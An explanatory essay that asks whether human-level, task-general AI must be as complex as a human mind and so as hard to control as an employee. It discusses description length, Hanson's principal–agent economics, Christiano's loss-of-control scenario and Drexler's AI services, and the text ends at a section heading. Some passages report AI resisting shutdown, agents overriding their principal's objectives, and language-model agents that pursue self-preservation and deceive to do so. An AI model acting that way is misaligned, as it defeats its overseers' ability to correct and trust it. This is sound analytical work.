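# Does Human-Level, Task-General AI Need Human-Like Complexity, and Would That Make It as Hard to Control as a Person?

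## The question and what complexity means

Task-general AI is AI that can do most of the tasks people do for pay, including tasks its makers did not specifically build it for. One argument about such a system joins two claims. The complexity claim is that a system able to replace workers across most tasks would have to be about as complex as human cognition. The control claim is that anything so complex would be about as hard to motivate and control as a person. An employer cannot directly decide what an employee wants, and often cannot tell from outside what the employee is really trying to do. If both claims are true, an employer would have the same problems with a machine that does the employee's work.

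In this argument, a motive is whatever in a system makes it steer towards some outcomes over others. The word does not imply that the system feels anything. Control is people's ability to direct, check, correct and stop a system.

Either claim could be false while the other is true. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects some reasons from the history of AI to doubt the complexity claim. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, although they allowed that there might be some trick that is to chess what the wheel is to the leg. Brute search turned out to be such a trick. Machines that relied largely on it beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Google's driverless car relied on a similar shortcut, a high-precision map of almost every road it would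 use. If machines can do most paid work with shortcuts like these, the complexity claim is false, and the control claim doesn't apply to the machines that take the jobs.

The control claim can fail because a system might be as intricate as a brain and still have only the purposes people give it. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) report wide agreement that motivation is integral to human intelligence, but they add that in deep learning systems the user or trainer supplies it. They say nobody knows how human-like the psychology of a general intelligence has to be. A machine that did have a human-like psychology, as they describe it, would fit the control claim closely, because it could suffer and would probably fear death, which would give it a reason to resist being switched off. They regard building such a worker as building a slave.

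People could also lose control of a task-general system that was not complex. For example, a fairly simple program that pursues reward might be hard to stop if it had enough computing power. Refuting the argument would therefore not show that task-general AI is safe.

How much we can learn about task-general AI from the record of current AI systems depends on how close they are to it. If a system that could replace workers must be far more complex than anything now running, years of obedient chatbots or a run of alarming incidents are only weak evidence about it. If the best current systems are already close, every safeguard that worked or failed is direct evidence.

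How close current systems are to human-level, task-general AI is disputed. Dietrich and colleagues thought it reasonably clear in 2024 that no artificial general intelligence existed. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises an argument that some current systems already qualify, provided that we judge machines as we judge people, by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. Test results have changed quickly since then. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its release on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-step office-style work. A ranking against other models does not show what share of real jobs any of them could do. A system might also come close to matching workers' abilities while remaining far simpler than they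 are, and its record would then be poor evidence for the claim that human-like complexity would make AI as hard to control as a person.

### Human-level, measured by jobs

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed defining human-level AI by employment, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints. A program passes his "employment test" if it can perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably measures progress. His sample list includes computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. To colleagues who might find this far too demanding, Nilsson replied that humans do all of those things. He also relaxed the test, as MIRI notes, by requiring only that machines be able to automate a job, whether or not any employer uses them for it,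 partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote Nilsson's preference for general-purpose, "educable" systems that people can teach any of thousands of jobs, over a special-purpose system for each. The preference matters because no single person could pass the entrance exam for every occupation on the list. A system that already knew all the jobs would hold the knowledge of a workforce, while one that could learn any job on demand would need only what a capable school-leaver has, plus time. The complexity required is very different in the two cases, and the employment test alone does not specify which kind of system is needed.

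Exams are also a risky substitute for jobs. Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that a machine's score on a human test can mislead, because experts designed these tests to distinguish between people, who share a great deal that the tests never check. The Turing-AGI Test, a newer proposal in *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, is closer to actual employment. A judge designs several days of work done through a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback, and the machine passes if it does as well as a skilled human. The test covers only remote work, which excludes the dishwasher and the roofer's helper, so passing it would not meet Nilsson's standard.

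A rival definition ignores jobs altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with new observations and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the player keeps them after correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one every time, but an intelligent player would notice biased coins and adapt. The full measure adds up performance over every environment that a computer could describe:

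Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it gets a lot of reward in one environment and almost none in the others.

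An agent can meet one definition without meeting the other. A paralegal's office is an intricate environment with a tiny weight in Legg and Hutter's sum, so an agent with a high Υ may still perform poorly there. Conversely, a large enough collection of specialised programs could do most listed jobs but fail in unfamiliar settings. The employment test better fits the question of replacing workers, and people can carry it out, whereas nobody can compute Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter's definition is still useful because it places no limits on an agent's inner workings, which leaves open whether an agent must be complex inside to perform well.

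### How current systems learn

Developers train language models in two ways. Both start with a network whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are initially random.

In imitation learning, developers train a system to reproduce examples of behaviour. For a language model, the examples are mostly human texts, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns spelling, grammar, facts and styles of argument, because they all help it predict the next token. Imitating a text can take more reasoning than writing it did. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites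 an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A model that correctly predicts the murderer's name in a detective story must have worked it out from the clues, while the novelist may have picked the murderer first and written the clues afterwards.

Reinforcement learning works without examples. The developer specifies an outcome and leaves the means open. The system acts and receives a reward, and the training program makes behaviour that led to high reward more likely. Legg and Hutter compare this with training an animal. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get treats, but in a broad sense its goal is whatever trick the trainer has decided to reward.

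Developers train most large models first by imitation and then in a much shorter post-training stage, which commonly combines further examples with reinforcement. The *A.X K2 Technical Report*, on a 2026 model from the Korean company SKT, attributes about 8.2 trillion of the model's roughly 8.5 trillion training tokens to the imitation stage.

### Four measures of complexity

"Complex" can mean at least four things when people apply it to such systems. Two of the meanings rest on description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces an object:

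K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer and p a program for it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has a tiny description length, because a few lines of code can print it. A trillion random coin flips have no such shortcut. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a constant. No procedure can calculate K in general, so in practice researchers look for upper bounds, which they get by exhibiting some short description.

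- Recipe complexity is the description length of the learning method and starting design, before any learning has happened. Legg's theorem, a limit on how simple a predictor can be if it is to learn every pattern up to a given complexity, concerns this quantity.
- Learned complexity is the description length of the finished system, including what it took in from data or experience.
- The number of parts is a plain count: synapses (the connections between neurons) in a brain, parameters in an artificial network.
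- Computation is the number of operations that it takes to train the system or to run it.

A model can have many parts but use only a few of them in each computation. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, but Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that only 49 billion are active. The network routes each token through a small selection of its parts, about one parameter in twenty. Training it still took two months on 4,000 processors.

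Between recipe complexity and learned complexity there is an exact relation. An untrained network is almost free to describe, however large it is: as *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out, its architecture and a random seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" starting values) specify it completely. Training then moves information from the data into the weights. Anyone who has the training code, the data and the seed can run the code and obtain the finished model, provided that the seed fixes every random choice along the way. Those three things therefore amount to a description of the model. It may not be the shortest description, but the shortest one cannot be longer:

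K(trained model) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

Finzi and colleagues state a general rule, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. The result of applying a procedure f to an input x can be no more complex than the two combined, plus a constant c that covers the instructions for putting them together. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* gives an example, a language model with 16 billion parameters. Its developers released the weights together with the training code, configurations and data mixtures. Someone who assembled the same data and repeated every step exactly would get the same 16 billion parameters.

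A short algorithm can produce a very complex system, but only if the added complexity comes from data or chance. Intelligence could therefore come from a simple algorithm even if the resulting mind is enormously complex.

The inequality gives an upper bound, which is sometimes high. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each its weights take up about 1.1 × 10^13 bits. Its training tokens come to about 1.4 × 10^14 bits before compression, at roughly 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand. The weights therefore give the tighter bound.

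Even the size of that file overstates how much a model has learned. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) measured learned complexity by having a student network generate candidate training examples and a stronger teacher network select which ones to use. The record stores only the selections. The candidates can be regenerated from a shared seed, so the selections and the training program are enough to rebuild the student. For language models trained with the usual balance of size and data, the record came to about one bit per parameter. Larger networks also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. The method encodes the student, which only approximates its teacher, and the experiments stop at billions of parameters, but the direction of the result matters more than these limits for a claim about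 complexity.

Another approach measures how much a model improves during training. It takes the bits needed to encode the training data while the model is still learning and subtracts the bits needed once it has finished. Qiu and colleagues treated the difference as a rough heuristic. A few months later, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that this difference can serve as an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the parameters that the training method tends to produce.

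Description length is seriously incomplete as a measure of complexity because it ignores computation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning program are short, so by the inequality the finished network also has a small description length. Yet its weights fill megabytes, and producing them took thousands of hours on specialised chips. Finzi and colleagues argue that it is wrong to say AlphaZero learned next to nothing. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Computation also matters for control, because human supervisors have limited time and may be unable to predict what a system will do even if its description is short.

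### Genome, wiring and weights

A biological version of the inequality replaces code, data and seed with the fertilised egg, everything that reaches the brain afterwards, and the accidents of growth. In *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, the blogger qudent uses it to estimate that the complexity of an adult mind is under 300 megabytes. At most 10–15% of the human genome seems to carry relevant information, which comes to 75–115 megabytes for the whole body. The language that an American child overhears before the age of ten adds perhaps 150 megabytes of text. The estimate is weakest on experience, because it assumes that talk already contains most of what a child learns from seeing and handling things. A raw recording of a childhood would be vastly larger. The estimate also leaves out randomness and individual character.

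Michael Nielsen compares the genome with the brain's wiring in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs out of roughly 3 billion. Each base pair is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of that difference concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumes half for the sake of argument. That leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English.

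A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Nielsen uses ten numbers for each one, which he calls a coarse description, and estimates that recording them all takes about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times the genetic figure.

An artificial network can be measured on the same scale. Mistral has published the weights of its trillion-parameter model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes.

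| What the figure describes | Bits | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Human–chimpanzee genetic difference, half assigned to the brain (Nielsen) | 1.25 × 10^8 | Part of the brain's recipe complexity |
| Relevant part of the human genome (qudent) | 6–9 × 10^8 | Ceiling on the inherited recipe, whole body |
| Adult intelligence, from genome plus language (qudent) | under 2.4 × 10^9 | Learned complexity, without chance or raw sensation |
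| Trillion-parameter model at 1 bit each (rate from Qiu and colleagues) | 10^12 | Learned complexity, extrapolated |
| Trillion-parameter model at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10^13 | Storage; ceiling on learned complexity |
| Coarse description of the brain's wiring (Nielsen) | 7 × 10^16 | Number of parts, times the precision chosen |

Although the estimates are rough, the genome is clearly far too short to list the brain's connections. As Nielsen says, it must specify a broad architecture and some principles of growth, and a reasonable upbringing provides the rest. It is still unclear how short the part specific to intelligence is. The 125 million bits cover only what separates humans from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers themselves, and if the two species share most of the machinery of thought, the figure leaves most of it out.

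Comparing the model with the brain is much less reliable. On these numbers, the wiring takes about 4,400 times as many bits as the model, but most of that ratio comes from Nielsen's choice of precision. If each connection is stored as a single 16-bit number, as the model's parameters are, the ratio falls to 100. Qudent's estimate instead puts an adult's intelligence at less than a six-thousandth of the size of the model's file. The genome should be compared with the training code and architecture, which the table does not include, rather than with the weights. The table also does not count operations, and separate estimates of the brain's computation are even rougher.

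## The view that general ability is built from many parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought it was a mistake to look for a simple core of intelligence. In the early 1970s he and Seymour Papert began work on a theory they called the society of mind, and Minsky published a book of that name in the mid-1980s. Minsky wrote in its prologue that "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents. In their theory, each agent does something simple, and intelligence appears only when many agents work together in certain ways.

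Minsky and Papert expected so many parts because different tasks need fundamentally different mechanisms, according to the Academy of Achievement's profile of Minsky. A mechanism that recognises faces well may be useless for planning a route. On this view, psychologists should stop looking for a few basic principles and study how a mind manages many different mechanisms. In "Intelligence and Resourcefulness", a later chapter of the book, Minsky points out how rarely people do something like put a fork in their eye or leave by a window instead of a door. He asks what magical trick makes us so capable and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick."

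Minsky was describing human minds, which evolved, but an engineer might manage with fewer parts. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked in AI research, argues that this is unlikely for a system meant to replace human workers in general. People do a very wide range of tasks, he writes in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, and AI systems had succeeded at only a few of them. Even if a relatively simple system might be enough for each task, doing all of them might take a complex one. On this view, the chess machines that won by brute search are no evidence against the complexity claim, because automating most jobs with such shortcuts would take thousands of them.

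How complex the whole would be depends on how much the tasks have in common. In terms of description length, the shortest system that does n tasks can be no longer than n separate systems put together:

K(all n tasks) ≤ K(task 1) + K(task 2) + … + K(task n) + c

where c covers the instructions for choosing among them. If the tasks share nothing, the total comes close to this ceiling. If translating contracts, answering customers and writing reports all draw on the same knowledge of language, it may be far lower. Hanson's argument needs the tasks to share fairly little.

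### Brains, brain cells and cockroaches

Hanson supports this by comparing two ways of building human-level AI. One is to emulate a brain, which means scanning it in fine detail and running a model of every cell on a computer. Each model has to reproduce only how the cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out, not how it reproduces or defends itself. The other way is ordinary AI, which needs algorithms to replace nearly everything useful that a whole brain does. People who expect ordinary AI soon and emulation much later are in effect betting that engineers will find a workable substitute for brains before they find one for brain cells.

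They could be right. A brain cannot be simpler than its cells, but the simplest substitute for a brain might be simpler than the simplest substitute for a cell. That would happen if evolution had found a needlessly complicated solution and built it out of cells that nobody can simplify. Hanson bets against this. Researchers have emulated some of the brain's first stages of processing sight and sound, and the cells' function there looks simple. Most cells in other organs also serve a simple function for the body.

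A reader of Hanson's post who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks objected that the lab found a whole network with a simple learning rule much easier to model than the chemistry of individual neurons. But the reader was counting chemistry that Hanson leaves out, and a network simple enough for a lab to simulate does not do what a brain does. A more serious weakness is that Hanson's comparison only ranks the two problems, so a substitute for a brain could be more complex than a substitute for a cell and still be fairly simple.

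In 2019 Hanson explained his view at greater length to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines. Most programs spend most of their running time on a few lines, so 100 of the 100,000 might account for 90 percent of it. The brain runs its parts in parallel, so the parts that do most of the processing would take up most of its volume. A neuroscientist who understood 90 percent of the brain by volume might then understand only a thousandth of the program. If Hanson is right, the number of connections in the brain is a poor guide to its description length. Most of the hundred trillion connections could repeat a few patterns, while most of the description would cover small structures that are rarely used but still necessary.

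Hanson's other example was insects. Computers had long ago passed the computing power of a cockroach, he said, yet no machine could do everything a cockroach does. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI systems had reached roughly the abilities of insects. The interviewers were thinking of testing this by checking whether neural networks could do some of a bee's mental tasks in simulation. That would not have satisfied Hanson, who wanted an artificial bee that could live in a hive, or at least a simulated insect that could survive in a complicated world with predators and parasites. The interviewers said they hoped to find a simple task that networks failed at. Hanson expected that somebody would solve any such task a month later, and that this cycle would never end.

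His standard for insects is stricter than Nilsson's employment test. A cockroach has to control its own body, whereas an employer who wants a paralegal's work done doesn't need the paralegal's digestion or sense of balance. The example still applies to jobs to some extent, because a paralegal's year contains plenty of odd problems that come up once, and a machine that handles only the common ones leaves the rest to somebody else.

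### Small steps and the 2019 forecast

Hanson doubts that intelligence has a simple core that researchers might find in one or two great discoveries, because innovation elsewhere has mostly come in small steps. The best locomotives have improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, he told AI Impacts, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. Citations of research papers follow much the same distribution in every field, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. He finds the same pattern in what workers, firms and nations know, where most of the value lies in a great many specific tools.

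The citation data may be weaker evidence than Hanson would like, because researchers might cite an advance according to how it ranks within its own field. A field with enormous breakthroughs would then have the same citation pattern as a field with none. Hanson acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely. Small steps can also add up to a sudden change. None of the inventions that went into the first atomic bomb produced any explosive yield by itself, but the finished bomb yielded about 22 kilotons.

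Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who had debated Hanson for years, thought AlphaGo Zero had already refuted him. The program learned the board game Go without human examples and played better than earlier programs that had relied on them. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also described an experiment that could change his mind, in which researchers would vary a system's architecture and, separately, the effort they put into filling in its details. His view would stand if a better architecture improved performance by 10 percent, but a hundredfold improvement would mean that one team could leap far ahead with a single idea.

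Human origins are the obvious candidate for such a leap. Hanson reads the research as showing that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture. In his account, humans were somewhat better at watching others, copying them, controlling fine movements and making distinct sounds, and eventually became good enough at these things for skills to accumulate across generations. He takes this as evidence that the brain was not fundamentally redesigned. But it also fits the rival view that general ability comes from a simple learning method. If modest improvements in learning from others were enough to produce law, engineering and medicine, then most of human ability lies in what people have learned, and the learner may be comparatively simple.

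In the same interview, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, noted that AI researchers usually estimated about 50 years. Hanson distrusted that estimate because people tend to be overconfident about distant, abstract questions. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in twenty years, since they would remember the obstacles they had not overcome. He had also studied ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of US jobs were. The features that predicted automation had hardly changed in two decades, and increases in a job's automation had almost no effect on wages or the number of employees.

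That forecast came before large language models had changed anyone's work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems could often complete very large software-engineering jobs by 2026 if the results were easy to check. Its author had expected AI progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be much faster. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, employees estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 1.25 and, seven months later, by a factor of 4, though they probably overestimate the effect. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) quotes a description of a "magnitude-9 earthquake" in the programming profession, but also says that the evidence has not settled how close task-general AI is. Still, programming takes many specific skills, and it changed within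 seven years by far more than Hanson's extrapolation method would have suggested.

The forecast could be wrong even if Hanson is right about complexity. He assumed that people would have to supply most of the pieces, because evolution took a very long time to find them and no easy learning algorithm would find them again. But developers of language models write only the training program, and the network learns the pieces from data. A finished model may well contain the equivalent of Hanson's 100,000 lines even though its recipe complexity is low. If so, the many-parts view describes the model correctly but is wrong about how long it takes to build.

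### Employees, firms and smarter agents

Hanson accepts that a system able to replace workers would be complex, but he does not conclude that it would be unusually hard to control. He expects AI systems to enter the economy as employees and firms do, by working for others. Economists have studied such arrangements for decades as principal–agent problems. The principal wants something done, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf. This differs from Minsky's use of "agent" for a mindless part of a mind. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and may have different interests.

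An employer cannot see exactly how hard an employee is working, so the contract cannot simply penalise slacking, and the employee may be able to get more than the job would otherwise have to pay. Economists call the extra an agency rent. An agency failure occurs when the principal, here the employer, gets less of what he wants because the relationship is difficult to manage.

Hanson applied these ideas to a scenario that Christiano published in 2019. Christiano worried that machine learning is much better at goals that are easy to measure, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, than at helping Bob work out whether he should. As AI took over more of the economy, companies would pursue profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints without reducing crime. Systems that sought influence for its own sake would also tend to spread. Eventually an automated corporation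 might take the money and run, or an automated police force might defend itself against being shut down. Christiano did not expect a single malicious machine to take over suddenly.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson treats this as a prediction of enormous agency failure and says that nothing in the economics supports it. He thinks it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent produces 100 units of value and 10 are lost, the principal gets 90. If a more capable agent produces 200 and 20 are lost, the principal gets 180. The principal would end up worse off only if losses grew much faster than output.

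Economists have found that agency problems are worse when the agent can hide more information and actions, when results depend more on luck, when either side is impatient or dislikes risk, when the agent is difficult to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate with each other. Intelligence is not among these factors, and the standard models usually predict modest rents even though they assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom. He suspects that the child would be better off with cleverer ministers to choose from.

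Even if Hanson is right that intelligence does no harm by itself, a complex AI system might be worse on other items in his list. Its owner may not be able to tell what it knows, and many copies of one system might coordinate easily.

Christiano replied that the standard models assume the principal is perfectly rational too. If the principal reasons less well than the agent, the agent can work out things that the principal cannot, and most economists would represent this as the agent having more information, which is on Hanson's list. In Christiano's version of the child ruler example, the trouble starts when the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to hand over more and more decisions, until the competition between the kingdoms is too complicated for the child to follow. Christiano said he was worried that people would lose their influence over the future,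 and that property rights might not hold up well enough to protect them. He was not predicting that rents would make people poorer than before.

Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause agency problems, mainly information about the agent's ability and effort. He saw no reason to think smarter agents have much more of this information. He said some models did combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, without producing huge rents. When a reader asked which models, he linked to a general search for papers on principals and agents.

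Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then searched this literature and consulted several economists who work on contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that small changes in a model's assumptions could lead to very different results, so conclusions about one situation often do not carry over to another. Most of the models assume that courts will enforce any contract. Most also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the case where an AI system does something disastrous that nobody had thought of. Economists' measure of agency rents also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as an employee saving up his wages, buying a gun and shooting his employer.

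Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing research doesn't contradict Christiano's scenario but has little bearing on it. Hanson objected that he had never called the research strong evidence against Christiano. He had said that anyone who expects AI to differ radically from the usual cases has to argue for that view. He also thought that principals in ordinary life are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists had good reason to model this unawareness if it mattered.

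Carlier and Davidson report that agency rents tend to be higher when the task is more complex, which bears more directly on the control claim than any result about intelligence. An employer could therefore lose more to an AI system because the work was hard to check, whatever the system's internal structure. Competition lowers these rents, and it might be fierce among AI systems, since copying a program is much easier than training another skilled worker.

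Historical cases have not settled the argument either. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that political agents betray their principals all the time, sometimes with disastrous results. Hanson replied that a few examples do not show that smarter agents are worse on average. A commenter suggested that a better test would be to compare how often advisers deposed child monarchs and adult emperors. If the rates were the same, the gap in understanding between ruler and adviser would seem to make little difference. In 2023, S. Phelps and R. Ranson tested language models directly, using a simple online shopping task in which the interests of principal and agent conflicted. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and on the more capable GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-4 adjusted less to changes in who knew what and held more rigidly to its earlier training. Two models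 and one task are too few to establish whether the problem grows with ability.

In 2023 Hanson restated his position that large organisations are already "super-intelligences" compared with individual people, and that competition between them keeps them tolerable. He expected some AI ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thought people would do fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the economy. Liron Shapira replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) that our experience of managing groups of humans tells us very little about an AI far more intelligent than any person or organisation. He had in mind something smarter than a hundred John von Neumanns thinking a hundred times as fast, and expected it within a decade or two. Hanson answered that Shapira could not use the machine's superintelligence to explain why its owners would fail to notice and control its early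 growth. Another commenter responded that developers had no good way to measure dangerous abilities during training and no automatic way to stop a run that developed them.

Shapira's objection is strongest against machines far above human level. A system that can just about replace a paralegal is much closer to the cases economists have studied, although it also differs from an employee in ways that matter for control. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Shapira is about how long AI would stay near that level.

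### Services without a single will

Hanson's AI workers could still be agents with interests of their own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a version of the many-parts view in which most of them would not be. He calls his model comprehensive AI services, where each service does a bounded task for whoever asks for it. The blogger Scott Alexander used translation as his example in a *Book Review* of the report the same year. A future Google Translate might handle hundreds of languages and multilingual puns better than any human, but it would have no wish to take over the world, or even to become better at translating. Engineers can build abilities separately, as they did with the car, the crane and the gun, while evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body.

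In Drexler's model, a collection of separate services has general ability because one of those services is developing new ones. When a client brings an unfamiliar task, some services interpret and clarify the request with the client, others build and test a system for it, and others monitor the system in use. AI research is also made up of tasks, so automating them makes the collection grow faster. The collection as a whole would be "educable" in Nilsson's sense, but the program that did a particular job would not need to be the one that learned how to do it.

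Drexler gives several reasons why such a collection need not pursue any goal of its own. A system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals. For example, developers train translation systems on text about every subject, but the systems still only translate. Several rational agents working together also need not behave like a single agent with one goal. If a task has limits on time and resources, a plan to gather power over many years would not help complete it. Such services might also need less internal complexity, because a theorem that capable agents must contain a model of their world does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Finally, he argues that services with different knowledge and roles would find it hard to conspire, especially if some compete to propose solutions while others look for flaws.

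If Drexler is right, the whole collection of services could need human-like complexity without being as hard to control as a person. But dividing a system into parts doesn't guarantee this, since on Minsky's theory a person is also a collection of mindless parts, and people have purposes that last for decades. In Drexler's model, the safeguard is that services pass requests and results to each other through interfaces that people can inspect and change. As Hanson observes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Drexler's critics seem to agree with him that interfaces are easier to see and control than the insides of a service. Drexler warned that services could still help criminals, produce addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also wanted more research on how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among them.

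The critics mainly doubted whether separate services could compete with a single agent. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought that services would come first, but that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had outperformed systems that people had divided into stages. Another critic whom Hanson quotes argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts, and that combining modules for a new task would require a broad understanding of the world. Peter McCluskey gave the example of curing cancer. If people had to split the problem into smaller goals and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from an autonomous agent. He was not sure that the delay would tempt anyone to use such an agent, but he found the example unsettling.

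Alexander had similar doubts. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for instance, offers few past examples to learn from and seems to need common sense drawn from many fields. Intelligent creatures also choose what to look at, what to read and whom to ask, and a system that never made such choices might fall behind one that did. If services are less effective than agents, people will want agents, and somebody will build them. Alexander said he did not understand why Drexler disagreed with this.

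Hanson sided mostly with Drexler and compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. Economists who study why firms make some things themselves and buy others have found that large size helps a firm mainly when activities need tight coordination or contracts are hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expected AI systems to follow the same pattern and thought the critics were making the beginner's mistake of underestimating how hard it is to build large software without internal structure.

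### Language models and the agent teams of 2026

Four years after the report, Drexler reviewed how it had held up. He thought the overall picture still fitted, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers and users then adapted it to particular jobs with further training or instructions. In 2019 he had argued that a single general agent would be the more complex option because it would have to combine a great variety of functions in one system. He now wrote that language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively.

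He also came to think that general agents were easier to build than he had believed and that people would probably build them, though he still saw no good reason to prefer a single powerful agent to a well-organised set of services. In his view, language models had no fixed goals of their own. He had been right that a system could have knowledge without a will, but a prompt could give a model something very like a will by having it play a character with goals, even one who planned to conquer the world.

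Developers have since built such agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents that navigate the internet on their own, carry out a wide range of online tasks, and increasingly serve as personal assistants and virtual coworkers. On some kinds of work, agents can run for very long periods, alone or in teams, with little or no supervision. The critics were right that people would want systems they could hand a whole job to.

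These systems fit Drexler's picture in some respects. A team often has a supervising agent that divides the job among specialised agents, and the team stops when the job is done. Part of the team's ability comes from how the agents are organised. Redwood Research expects models to become significantly more useful through fairly simple improvements to scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The teams also pursue goals that somebody has assigned, unlike a unified agent with long-term goals of its own.

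They fit less well in other respects. The specialists in a team can all be copies of one general model with different instructions, so they may share the same blind spots and bad tendencies. That weakens Drexler's case against conspiracy, which depended on services differing from one another. The pieces of work have also become much larger. A bilingual reader can check a translation in an hour or so, but an agent working unsupervised for days makes many decisions between one interface and the next.

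Hanson's economics is useful for describing these systems, whatever it implies about how dangerous they are. Kolt applies principal-agent theory and the common law of agency to them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the theory to relations inside a team. A supervising agent knows less about each piece of work than the agent doing it, just as the user knows less than the supervisor. The paper cites evidence that language-model agents can acquire goals such as self-preservation and deceive people or other agents to pursue them. Somebody can check the work at each handover in a team, but an agent can also use the handover to hide something from the one that gave it the job.

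## The view that general ability requires a human-like mind

Hanson and Drexler picture AI systems that work for somebody, even if some work badly or dishonestly. Other writers think that a machine with fully general ability would need a human-like mind. The physicist David Deutsch concludes that such a machine would be a person, so nobody could rightly own it or make it obey. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith conclude that nobody can build one, so there is nothing to fear.

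Proponents of this view mean slightly different things by a human-like mind. Deutsch requires only that the machine think the way people do, whatever its hardware. Landgrebe and Smith believe it would have to reproduce the workings of the brain.

### Why Deutsch wants a disobedient machine

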